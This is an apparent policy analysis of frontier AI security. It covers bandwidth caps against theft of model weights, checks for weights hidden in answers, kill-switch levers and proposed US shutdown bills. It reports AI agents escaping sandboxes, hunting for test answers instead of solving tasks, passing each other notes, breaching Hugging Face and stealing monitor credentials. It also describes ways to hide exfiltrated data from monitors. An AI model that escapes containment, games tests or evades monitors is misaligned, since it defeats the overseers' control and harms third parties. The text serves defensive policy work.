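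A standard should therefore set a minimum time for stealing a model, and assume the model is compressed, instead of fixing one rate for every site. If the rule were 90 days at 1 bit per parameter, the cap for a trillion-parameter model would be about 129 kbit/s. At 3 bits per token, that is enough to send 43,000 tokens a second, which is more text than 8,000 people could read in that time. The cap would be workable for a company whose staff read the model's answers, but too low for one whose AI agents send large amounts of code out of the protected network.

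Operators can also make the pieces harder to assemble by regularly reordering the model's internal units. Consistent reordering doesn't change the model's answers, but pieces copied on different days would no longer fit together. The thief would have to undo each reordering or use more bandwidth. Brown and colleagues preferred a hidden watermark in the weights, which takes few resources and helps trace a stolen copy, though only after the theft.

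### Checking answers for hidden data

A careful thief would hide pieces of the weights inside normal-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a way to catch this. A separate, trusted server regenerates a sample of answers, using the same prompt and the same random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) for each. An honest server will have produced almost exactly the same words. Hardware causes small differences, but they leave little room for a hidden message.

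On an open model with 30 billion parameters, this check cut the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, which slows theft at least 200-fold. For the site emitting 18 Mbit/s, it would leave the thief 90 kbit/s. At that rate, the theft would take almost three years, or about four months if the weights were compressed to 1 bit per parameter.

These times apply only to a thief who wants to remain unnoticed. One who doesn't mind being caught can use the full 18 Mbit/s until somebody intervenes, so the site still needs a cap. The check also works only if the attacker doesn't control the verification server. The tests covered models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the ones a mandatory standard would protect.

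### What laboratories have adopted

RAND's 2024 security levels include hardware limits on output rates at SL4. Its experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it. They may have had different sites in mind, since the first view fits a training campus and the second fits a public service with millions of users.

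A year later, Anthropic announced the first controls of this kind. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on data leaving the computing environments that hold its model weights. When bandwidth use is unusual, the system can block the suspicious traffic. The limits were among more than 100 new security measures, and Anthropic considered them more experimental than the rest.

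Anthropic said the limits were not yet low enough to make theft very difficult, but it expected to reach that point over time. The earliest benefit was that staff had to find out what data was leaving, and why, before they could set any limits. This also made suspicious traffic easier to detect. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to confine weights to air-gapped networks, and that the bandwidth controls were a step toward that.

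Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the company has come since then. As of mid-2026, the controls reportedly still lacked hardware enforcement. Anthropic employees helped write both the compression and verification papers, so work on tighter limits has continued. But the public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections. No other leading laboratory appears to have published a comparable account.

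It is reasonable for companies to keep their bandwidth caps secret, because a thief could use a published cap to decide how fast to send data out. But a regulator could require companies to report confidentially their caps, the sizes of their models, and how long stealing a model would take under those caps. Government inspectors could then test the figures.

### Air gaps and weight enclaves

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies the cap to data passing from each weight enclave into the rest of the air-gapped SL5 network. A thief who slowly moved the weights out of an enclave within the cap would still need a way out of the isolated network.

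Training, fine-tuning, answering questions and studying the model's internal workings all happen inside an enclave. Researchers elsewhere on the SL5 network send in approved code and questions and get results back.

The draft has each company set its own rate limit, low enough to make theft infeasible within an acceptable time, given the size of its models and the attackers it expects. This approach assumes that the models are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and the draft calls for other controls where they are not.

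AI agents could strain that assumption, because an automated research program might produce far more code and data than human staff. The draft suggests several ways to save bandwidth. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move inside the enclave. The enclave can also remove the model's intermediate reasoning and send only the final answer. Or the most capable model could write only the plan for an experiment and leave the work to weaker models outside. A 2,000-token plan takes 36,000 bits, and the weaker models could turn it into millions of tokens of code without any more data leaving the enclave.

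The company must also test, at intervals it chooses, whether data can get out. A useful test would have testers put a terabyte of random data in the enclave and try to move it out through every exit at once. Random data cannot be compressed, so the test would measure the true combined rate. Testing after every significant network change makes sense, because a new maintenance line can defeat the cap without anyone intending it.

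### Drives and training across campuses

Transfers too large for the cap have to travel on encrypted physical media. A courier who takes a one-terabyte drive to a site four hours away moves data at an average of 556 Mbit/s, more than 500 times the rate of a 1 Mbit/s line. However, none of the data arrives until the end of the trip.

Regular deliveries also weaken the cap's protection. If terabytes leave the building every day on drives, one more drive may not attract attention. The usual precautions are to have two people accompany each drive, send the decryption key separately, and record every departure and arrival.

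Training one model across several campuses conflicts with these rules. Each campus trains on different data, and the campuses then combine their updates, each of which can be as large as the model itself. A 400 Gbit/s link can carry one such update in 20 seconds, but under a 1 Mbit/s cap the transfer would take three months. Conventional training combines updates constantly, so even a four-hour courier trip is far too slow.

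Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative way to train across campuses despite the limits: campuses could do reinforcement learning and exchange their updates once a day on drives. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Each campus could collect attempts for a day without communicating with the others. By evening, though, each campus would be using a day-old model, which could make the training less efficient.

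The draft leaves the conflict unresolved and calls for creative solutions. If its paired encryptors proved secure against attacks by a leading state, a fast link might replace the drives. But that link would have no useful cap on outbound bandwidth, so the data would be protected only by the encryption and by the security of the campus at the other end.

Reliability is also a problem. A link with two encryptors at each end works only when all four do, since the safe response to a failure is to stop the traffic. If each works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, the link will be down for about 35 hours a year. The authors have not yet decided how to provide backups.

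A regulator would probably have to choose between allowing multi-campus training with weaker protection and requiring the most sensitive runs to stay on one campus. The second option favors companies that can get enough electricity at a single site. It would also be hard to impose on laboratories that have already built linked campuses.

### Data diodes and guards on classified networks

Classified networks have long faced a similar problem, and they often use stricter devices than a bandwidth cap, such as data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. In a typical optical design, one side has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver, so no software can send anything back. A diode that faces inward lets a secret network take in public data without releasing any of its own.

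An AI facility could use diodes for most of its incoming traffic. Greenblatt pointed out that such sites may receive far more data than they send, so one-way cables could help, although he was unsure how easy they would be to build. With a 10 Gbit/s diode for incoming data and a separate 1 Mbit/s line for outgoing data, a facility could receive a terabyte of training data in 13 minutes but would need 93 days to send a terabyte out. An ordinary 10 Gbit/s connection often has the same capacity in both directions, so a thief could send stolen data out as fast as the facility receives data.

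With a diode, the receiver cannot confirm that data has arrived or request missing data, so the sender has to add redundant data or repeat the transmission. A diode also cannot replace the cap, because a model is of little use to anyone outside if its answers never leave.

A cross-domain guard handles traffic between networks with different levels of secrecy. It checks each message against a set of rules, such as which format is permitted, and blocks anything that fails. In some systems a person also reviews the message. The NIST text reprinted in the SL5 draft closely associates these guards with preventing exfiltration.

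Guards work best on messages with a fixed structure, such as a list of coordinates. A model's answers can be about anything, and a paragraph that satisfies every rule may still contain hidden data. A cap limits how much data leaves but does not check its content. An enclave could use both, with a guard that lets through only plain text in an approved format and a cap on the total amount sent.

### If encryption weakens

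Encryption methods sometimes fail. In 2022, researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, then a candidate for US encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. A similar break in a widely used algorithm could undo protections that an AI data center relies on.

Much of a facility's security depends on cryptography, which protects checkpoints on drives and traffic between campuses and lets accelerators verify that their software is genuine. If someone breaks an algorithm, an attacker may be able to read stolen files or run forged software. Spies can also record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later, although the model it contains may be old by then.

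A bandwidth cap built into the hardware does not depend on any secret or mathematical assumption. A line that can physically carry only 1 Mbit/s will carry no more than that even if a cryptographic algorithm is broken. But if a programmable device enforces the cap and accepts any update with a valid digital signature, an attacker who can forge signatures can raise the cap. The safest design has no way to change the rate remotely.

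The possibility of such a failure also strengthens the case against exceptions to the cap, because a drive full of weights and a fast link between campuses both rely on encryption. Using encryptors from two suppliers guards against a flaw in one company's product, but not against a flaw in an algorithm that both products use. A binding standard should therefore require different algorithms as well as different suppliers.

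### What a cap cannot stop

A bandwidth cap limits only data sent over the network. It doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, and a thief who gives up on the network because of the cap becomes more likely to try this. A cap therefore also requires exit searches and controls on equipment.

Small secrets can also get through a bandwidth limit. Ten pages of notes on a training method take up about 240,000 bits, which a 1 Mbit/s line can carry in a quarter of a second. RAND considers a model's architecture much easier to leak than its weights because it is similarly small, and an engineer can remember it.

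A cap also cannot prevent a distillation attack, in which an attacker trains another model to imitate the original's answers. The site that serves a million tokens a second produces a billion tokens of answers in 17 minutes, and they all look like ordinary business. Brown and colleagues note that such copies are typically much weaker than the original, but they can still be useful. Account limits and monitoring for suspicious questions are better defenses. Anthropic has called for action against large-scale model copying, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026).

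Finally, an intruder may use the model without copying it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in 2026 to obtain an access key, then used Anthropic's models for work outside their assignments. They had access for several weeks. For about two weeks, this included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological information. Nobody took any weights, so a cap on outbound bandwidth would have made no difference. Anthropic contained the access 90 minutes after learning of it.

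## How a kill switch would stop a model or a facility

A kill switch can act on a user's access, a model's tools, a training run, a cluster of machines or a whole site. The narrowest kind of shutdown removes a user's access, as eventually happened to the contractors who misused Anthropic's models in 2026. A model without tools can still answer questions, but it can't run code, browse the web or send a payment. Ending one training run leaves the rest of the cluster free for other work. Shutting down a site stops everything in it, including the alarms and security logs unless they have their own power supply.

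Cutting off only some of a model's users takes preparation. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models. Anthropic had no way to separate them from US users, so it cut off everyone, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*.

### Six levers

The table lists the methods from least to most forceful. The times are rough estimates for a site that has prepared for a shutdown.

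| Lever | What it stops | Time to take effect | Loss | How service returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Nothing outright; slows a model or its chips | Seconds | Speed | Raise the limit |
| Revoking credentials | A user's access or a model's tools | Seconds to an hour | Work that relied on them | Issue new credentials |
| Ending jobs | A training run, test or service | About a minute | Work since the last checkpoint | Reload the checkpoint |
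| Isolating the network | Traffic into and out of a cluster | Seconds to minutes | Service to outside users | Check the machines, then reconnect |
| Disabling chips | All calculation on those chips | Minutes today; possibly days with expiring licenses | Everything in the chips' memory | Reboot, check firmware, reload |
| Cutting power | A hall or a whole site | Seconds, if batteries and generators are cut off too | The same, plus some broken hardware | Restart in stages over hours or days |

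Throttling is useful when staff don't yet understand an alarm. They can limit how much text a model produces or lower the power each accelerator may draw. A task that takes ten hours at full speed takes 100 hours at a tenth of the speed, which gives staff 90 more hours to investigate. Throttling does little to stop brief actions, such as deleting a database with a command of only a few words.

Revoking credentials can take time to work. Many services accept signed digital passes and check only the signature and the expiry time, so a pass that lasts an hour may keep working for up to an hour after staff cancel the account behind it. An attacker who has stolen the signing key can also make new passes, so staff have to replace the key.

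An administrator ends a job by sending a command to the scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines. Slurm and Kubernetes, two widely used schedulers, normally give a program 30 seconds to exit before forcing it to. If the operator saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a stop wastes 15 minutes of work on average. For 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, the lost work costs $50,000, and every idle hour costs another $200,000. Many schedulers restart failed jobs automatically, so the stop command has to cancel the restart too.

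Staff can cut a facility's network in two places. Cutting the external links interrupts a theft or an attack on outsiders, but the model keeps running inside. Cutting the links between accelerators halts a large training run, because each chip depends on results from the others.

In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised that organizations using AI agents maintain an emergency shutdown capability, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre also recommended separating the machines that run the model from those where agents carry out actions. Staff can then stop the model from issuing new commands by cutting the link between them, even if some programs it has started cannot be found. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction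 it has already sent.

### A working example

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central service the company already runs that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. The service can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI stops a running job. Each job gets an ID when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system has Control Room mark the ID as terminated, and later requests fail. This can take up to 35 seconds because servers store recent permissions for a short time instead of checking again at every request. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change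 the code of their own jobs.

If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all requests. An attacker who crashes it therefore can't free a model, but can stop everyone's research. A service that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, which would cost about $1.8 million for the cluster of 100,000 accelerators. That cost is tolerable for research, but the same downtime would be much harder to accept for a model that hospitals rely on. OpenAI uses separate systems to take down its public models.

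OpenAI had good reason to build a better kill switch. On September 20, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system. A monitor noticed the model contacting an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch then failed. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models and resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

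### Chips that need permission to run

A software kill switch works only if the hardware underneath carries out its commands. For this reason, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called in 2025 for kill switches built into AI clusters, according to TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*. Administrators can already turn off servers over the management network, but an intruder on that network could turn them back on.

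*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each accelerator. Each block performs a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and stops when its "usage allowance" runs out. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random number and sends it to an authorizer, which could be a regulator. The authorizer signs a license for that number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance. As in attestation, the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old license.

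A stolen chip stops on its own when licenses stop arriving, so the authorizer doesn't have to reach it to disable it. A thief would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 percent of the area of an Nvidia H100 accelerator.

However, the design would be slow to stop chips in an emergency. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't halt legitimate work. A chip with a three-day license could keep running for up to three days after the authorizer refused to renew it. The blocks would be more useful for controlling a restart. If staff cut the power, every allowance would return to zero, and nobody could use the chips again without new licenses. But the site would also have to wait for new licenses after every accidental outage.

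License requests also count toward the limit on how much data a site may send out. If each chip had 1,000 blocks and each block sent a 128-bit random number once a day, 100,000 accelerators would send about 150 kbit/s, or 15 percent of a 1 Mbit/s cap. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so a guard at the boundary could not detect pieces of a model hidden in them. If the authorizer's equipment were inside the site, the requests would not have to leave it, but the site's owner could tamper with the equipment.

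The signing keys are another weak point. Someone who stole them could issue unlimited licenses, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to approve each use, and giving different batches of chips different keys.

Licensed chips would take years to design, and replacing existing chips with them would take longer. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated such hardware mechanisms low in technological readiness, their category for tools that lack even working prototypes. They gave a high rating to data center controls, such as switches that turn off chips and limits on the links between chips. A standard written now could require those controls and leave licensed chips for a later version.

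### Batteries, generators and the red button

Cutting grid power may not stop a data center, because its backup equipment would respond as it does to any other outage. Batteries take over immediately and usually last several minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Many sites store enough fuel for a day or more, and some AI campuses have their own gas turbines.

To shut down the machines, staff have to disconnect both the grid and the batteries and prevent the generators from starting. Some operators give accelerators less backup power than storage, because a training run can resume from a checkpoint. At those sites, disconnecting only the grid would stop the training but leave the stored weights online.

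A careful shutdown ends the jobs first, then cuts power to the accelerators but keeps the cooling pumps running until the chips are cool. Cameras, alarms and door locks need their own power supply, or the shutdown would make a break-in easier.

Many data centers already have an emergency power-off button, often near an exit, that cuts power to the machines even when backup power is available. It protects people and equipment from fire, flooding and electric shock. Control PE-10 in SP 800-53 requires organizations to have such a switch, place it where authorized staff can reach it, and protect it from unauthorized use. The organization chooses which systems the switch covers. Control PE-11 requires backup power for an orderly shutdown or a move to a longer-term supply, so a site that follows both controls needs a switch that cuts off backup power too.

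A shutdown button that staff can reach quickly is also easy to press by mistake or to misuse. In January 2005, someone accidentally pressed the button at the data center that hosted LiveJournal, a blogging service, and took the service offline for about a day. In 2007, a disgruntled contractor deliberately pressed the button at the organization that runs most of California's electricity grid. This caused no blackouts, but technicians needed about seven hours to restore the computers.

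Restoring power can do more damage than cutting it. In 2017, an engineer disconnected the supply at a British Airways data center, and a surge during the reconnection damaged equipment, disrupting travel for about 75,000 passengers. At an AI campus, some accelerators would probably fail to restart. If one in 100 failed at a campus with 100,000 accelerators, and each repair took two technicians an hour, three pairs working around the clock would need about two weeks to fix all 1,000.

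PE-10 is a useful starting point for a binding rule, but it was designed for a fire in a computer room. It doesn't require anyone to test the switch, and the switch has no effect on a copy of the model at another site.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model, trained to be persistent, was responsible for most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Many copies of the models worked as separate agents, each with its own task.

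The sandboxes could reach one shared service, Artifactory, which downloaded software packages for them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs began using it in May to leave notes for one another. By May 26, they had found a way to send requests to the internet through it. An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance until much later.

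On June 26, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and knocked it offline. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on July 7.

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8. They were trying to find the test's answers instead of solving the tasks, some of which may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes.

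Some agents inferred that the answers might be on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. On July 10, one found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and passed them on. The next day, agents ran their own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they gained administrator-level access to several clusters. They ran code on 41 server processes in all and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests, according to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

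Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material. It then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights.

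OpenAI discovered its role through a separate alarm. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity by agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On July 20, OpenAI cut outbound network access and connected the activity to Hugging Face. It reported that it had shut down all jobs using the research model's family by July 23, then found and stopped another checkpoint on July 29.

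### What each lever would have done

Throttling might have helped before the breach. OpenAI found that agents given more time to reason were more likely to find and join the exchange of notes, so a tighter limit on reasoning time would probably have kept many of them out. But limiting traffic to Artifactory could have backfired by preventing the July 4 overload, which led responders to discover that agents had taken control of Artifactory.

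OpenAI revoked credentials on July 5, but the agents got around this within three days by using other flaws in the same service. On July 19, agents found key material left over from the earlier attack and used it to create a new administrator pass. Revocation works only if staff also replace the signing keys and fix the flaws.

Ending the jobs on June 27 would have stopped that run two weeks before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but it might only have delayed the breach. The tests were interrupted once in early July, and the breach came after OpenAI resumed them without understanding how the agents were cooperating.

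Network isolation would have helped most. After the rebuild, OpenAI could have cut Artifactory off from the internet and limited it to packages that staff had already downloaded. Even on July 11, cutting that connection would have stopped new commands. But agents had left a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, and only Hugging Face could remove it.

Some tests need the internet, so isolation isn't always an option. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described an incident in which models behaved deceptively during a cyber test for which it had intentionally allowed internet access.

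Disabling the chips or cutting the power would have stopped the models at any point, along with any unrelated work on the same machines. OpenAI didn't need to go that far because it could end the jobs, but it was slow to decide to do so. Control Room would not have shortened the five and a half hours on July 19, because its 35 seconds start only after someone has decided to stop a job.

The agents worked fast enough to do a lot in those hours. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. At that average rate of 163 an hour, the agents would have taken about 900 actions in five and a half hours and one or two in 35 seconds.

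Under the rules in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is a good model for a binding standard because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. OpenAI also found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

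### Copies, saboteurs and second approvals

A kill switch works only on copies of a model that the operator can find. OpenAI found the stray checkpoint on its own systems ten days after the alarm. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that large AI services run in many data centers, with backup systems that preserve work during an outage. If one site shuts down, another may take over its work automatically. A standard should require a register of every copy of the most capable models and a stop command that reaches all of them.

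Copies outside the company are much harder to stop. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward while a model is confined to data centers, but they are unsure it is possible once copies have spread to personal computers. The last resorts they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, either of which could do enormous harm. It is far better to prevent the spread by capping outbound data and having cloud companies check customers' identities, since a model might try to rent computers from them.

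A saboteur could use the switch to shut down a whole site without explosives, and a model that acts to keep itself running could try to disable it. The theft of the monitoring tool's credentials shows that agents can get close to such controls. The stop system should have its own network and credentials, which no AI agent can use, and a physical switch as a backup. Separate switches for each hall would limit the damage from a false trigger. An ordinary stop should preserve weights and logs, and only the tripwires that detect tampering should trigger erasure.

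Requiring two people to approve a shutdown makes sabotage harder but slows the response. If each of two officers has a 90 percent chance of answering within ten minutes, the chance of a timely shutdown is 81 percent when both must approve and 99 percent when either can order it. For research jobs, one person should be able to stop the work and two should have to approve a restart. An hour-long false stop would cost about $250,000 on the cluster of 100,000 accelerators, so one a month would cost only $3 million a year. Cutting power to a whole site is riskier and could require two people, provided both are always on duty there.

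Long pauses are much more expensive, which gives companies a reason to restart too early. After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Leaving 100,000 accelerators idle for that long would cost $67 million at the same rate. The restart should therefore require the second approval, preferably from someone whose job doesn't depend on finishing the training run.

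### Hospitals, utilities and the grid

Stopping a public model can hurt people who had nothing to do with the emergency. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that losing a model could disrupt customers' work overnight. Another executive in the article thought small companies would be most exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. A hospital that uses AI to write up notes can go back to typing them, but one that uses it to monitor patients for signs of deterioration needs a substitute immediately.

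Shutting a model down in stages reduces this harm. The operator could first cut off the model's access to tools, so that it can advise a nurse or an engineer but can't change anything. Next, it could move essential customers to an older model and shut down the suspect one. This works if the fault is confined to one model. If an intruder controls the whole cluster, the older model has to run outside it.

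Customers also need their own fallbacks. A contract for the same model through another cloud company would not help, because a shutdown should cover every copy. A different company's model might help if that company has enough spare capacity. If a provider with 40 percent of the market shut down, the others would have to handle two-thirds more traffic. Hospitals and utilities should therefore keep manual procedures for anything urgent, and perhaps a small model on their own machines, as Hugging Face advises for security teams. Barnett and colleagues would also add circuit breakers to systems such as power grids and stock markets to keep an AI failure from spreading.

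A sudden shutdown could also disrupt the power grid, because a large AI campus is one of its utility's biggest customers. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power at once. The grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand, and operators had to act to bring the voltage back down. An emergency shutdown of a gigawatt campus could have a similar effect. When there is time, the site should warn the grid operator and then reduce its power use over several minutes.

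Drills would show whether these measures work. A useful drill starts with an unannounced alarm and measures the time until staff have confirmed that every copy has stopped. It should also test the restart and the customers' fallbacks. Stopping a job on 1,000 accelerators for an hour would cost about $2,500, so a company could easily afford to do this monthly. Power cuts are harder on the equipment, and the best time to test one is before a new hall opens.

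## Who may order a shutdown

A company can stop its own model at any time, so a law on kill switches matters most when the company is unwilling or unprepared to do so. In the United States, two House bills would let a cabinet member order a shutdown, while a Senate bill would leave the decision to the company. In Britain, a proposed amendment would give a minister power over the data centers themselves. None of these proposals was law by early December 2026, but the US government had already used an export control law to force a company to withdraw two models.

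### The June 2026 order

Anthropic withdrew two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, and it lifted the controls on June 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Access returned on July 1.

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Mondaq, the government feared that hackers could use Mythos to find and exploit flaws in computer systems. British customers lost access without warning.

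The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that the episode showed that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules on when to use it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the argument.

Export law is also a poor tool for an emergency shutdown because it restricts who may receive a technology. Both models went completely offline only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship. If it could have, US citizens, including any hackers, would have kept their access. Britain's Export Control Act could cover AI as a technology with both civilian and military uses, but it has a similar limit because its main purpose is to stop sensitive technology from leaving the country.

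### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful models, and would let the government order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23 as H.R. 9917. Supporters quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office, say no current law guarantees that companies have this ability.

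The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. At $2 an hour per accelerator, that sum would rent 100,000 accelerators for about three weeks. The bill covers a company only if it also offers such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the revenue test would probably limit the bill to major AI developers and system builders. A company that trained a very capable model and used it only internally could fall outside the bill, though the model might be just as dangerous.

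Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and gentler steps, such as throttling a model or moving customers to an earlier version.

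Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. Any of four events would count:

- The model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
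- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, including a full shutdown, after determining that such an incident has occurred. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance by audit, remote data or on-site inspection. Verification matters because companies can lose track of copies, as OpenAI did in July.

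A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no time limit on a shutdown and no conditions for restarting.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher fine would total $7.3 billion over a year, so a company earning more than that from a model could lose more money by obeying the order than by paying the fine. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which may be a stronger threat to the largest companies.

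The bill is lenient about kill switches that don't work. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose kill switch failed during an escape, as OpenAI's did in September, could therefore avoid a fine by repairing it in that time. The bill doesn't require regular drills, which would expose many defects before an emergency.

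By November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on January 3. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

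The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a broader bill on federal oversight of AI from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development (including training), its use inside the company, or its release. The section would apply to any company, regardless of revenue, that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

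The Secretary could order a shutdown only if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve an AI system doing one of a few things, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

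The process has two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The Secretary would normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could delay notice if the risk were too urgent. The order would last up to 45 days. The company could request a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The department would have to show adequate evidence for the order, but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer.

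A final order would need a written finding with the facts and reasons behind it. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. Every order, provisional or final, would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the company met those conditions or the risk was no longer imminent. The Secretary would also have to answer any request to lift an order within 14 days.

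An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained in substantial part on its output, so a company could not escape the order by making small changes to the model and renaming it. The order could also bind cloud companies that knew about it and helped the developer break it. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The threat of prison addresses the risk that a rich company would treat a fine as a business expense.

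Section 8 does not require anyone to build or test a kill switch, or provide for inspections like those in the Kill Switch Act. The Secretary might order a shutdown and then learn that the company could not carry it out quickly.

The bill would also make section 8 the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would discourage improvised orders like the one in June, but officials could still give a different reason. Commerce might say it was controlling foreign access to a sensitive technology. The clause would conflict with the Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both bills unchanged, because no other law could authorize such an order unless it expressly mentioned section 8. Congress could fix this by adding a reference to section 8 in the Kill Switch Act.

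LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On November 19, Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve stricter state laws, but no new text had appeared a week later.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

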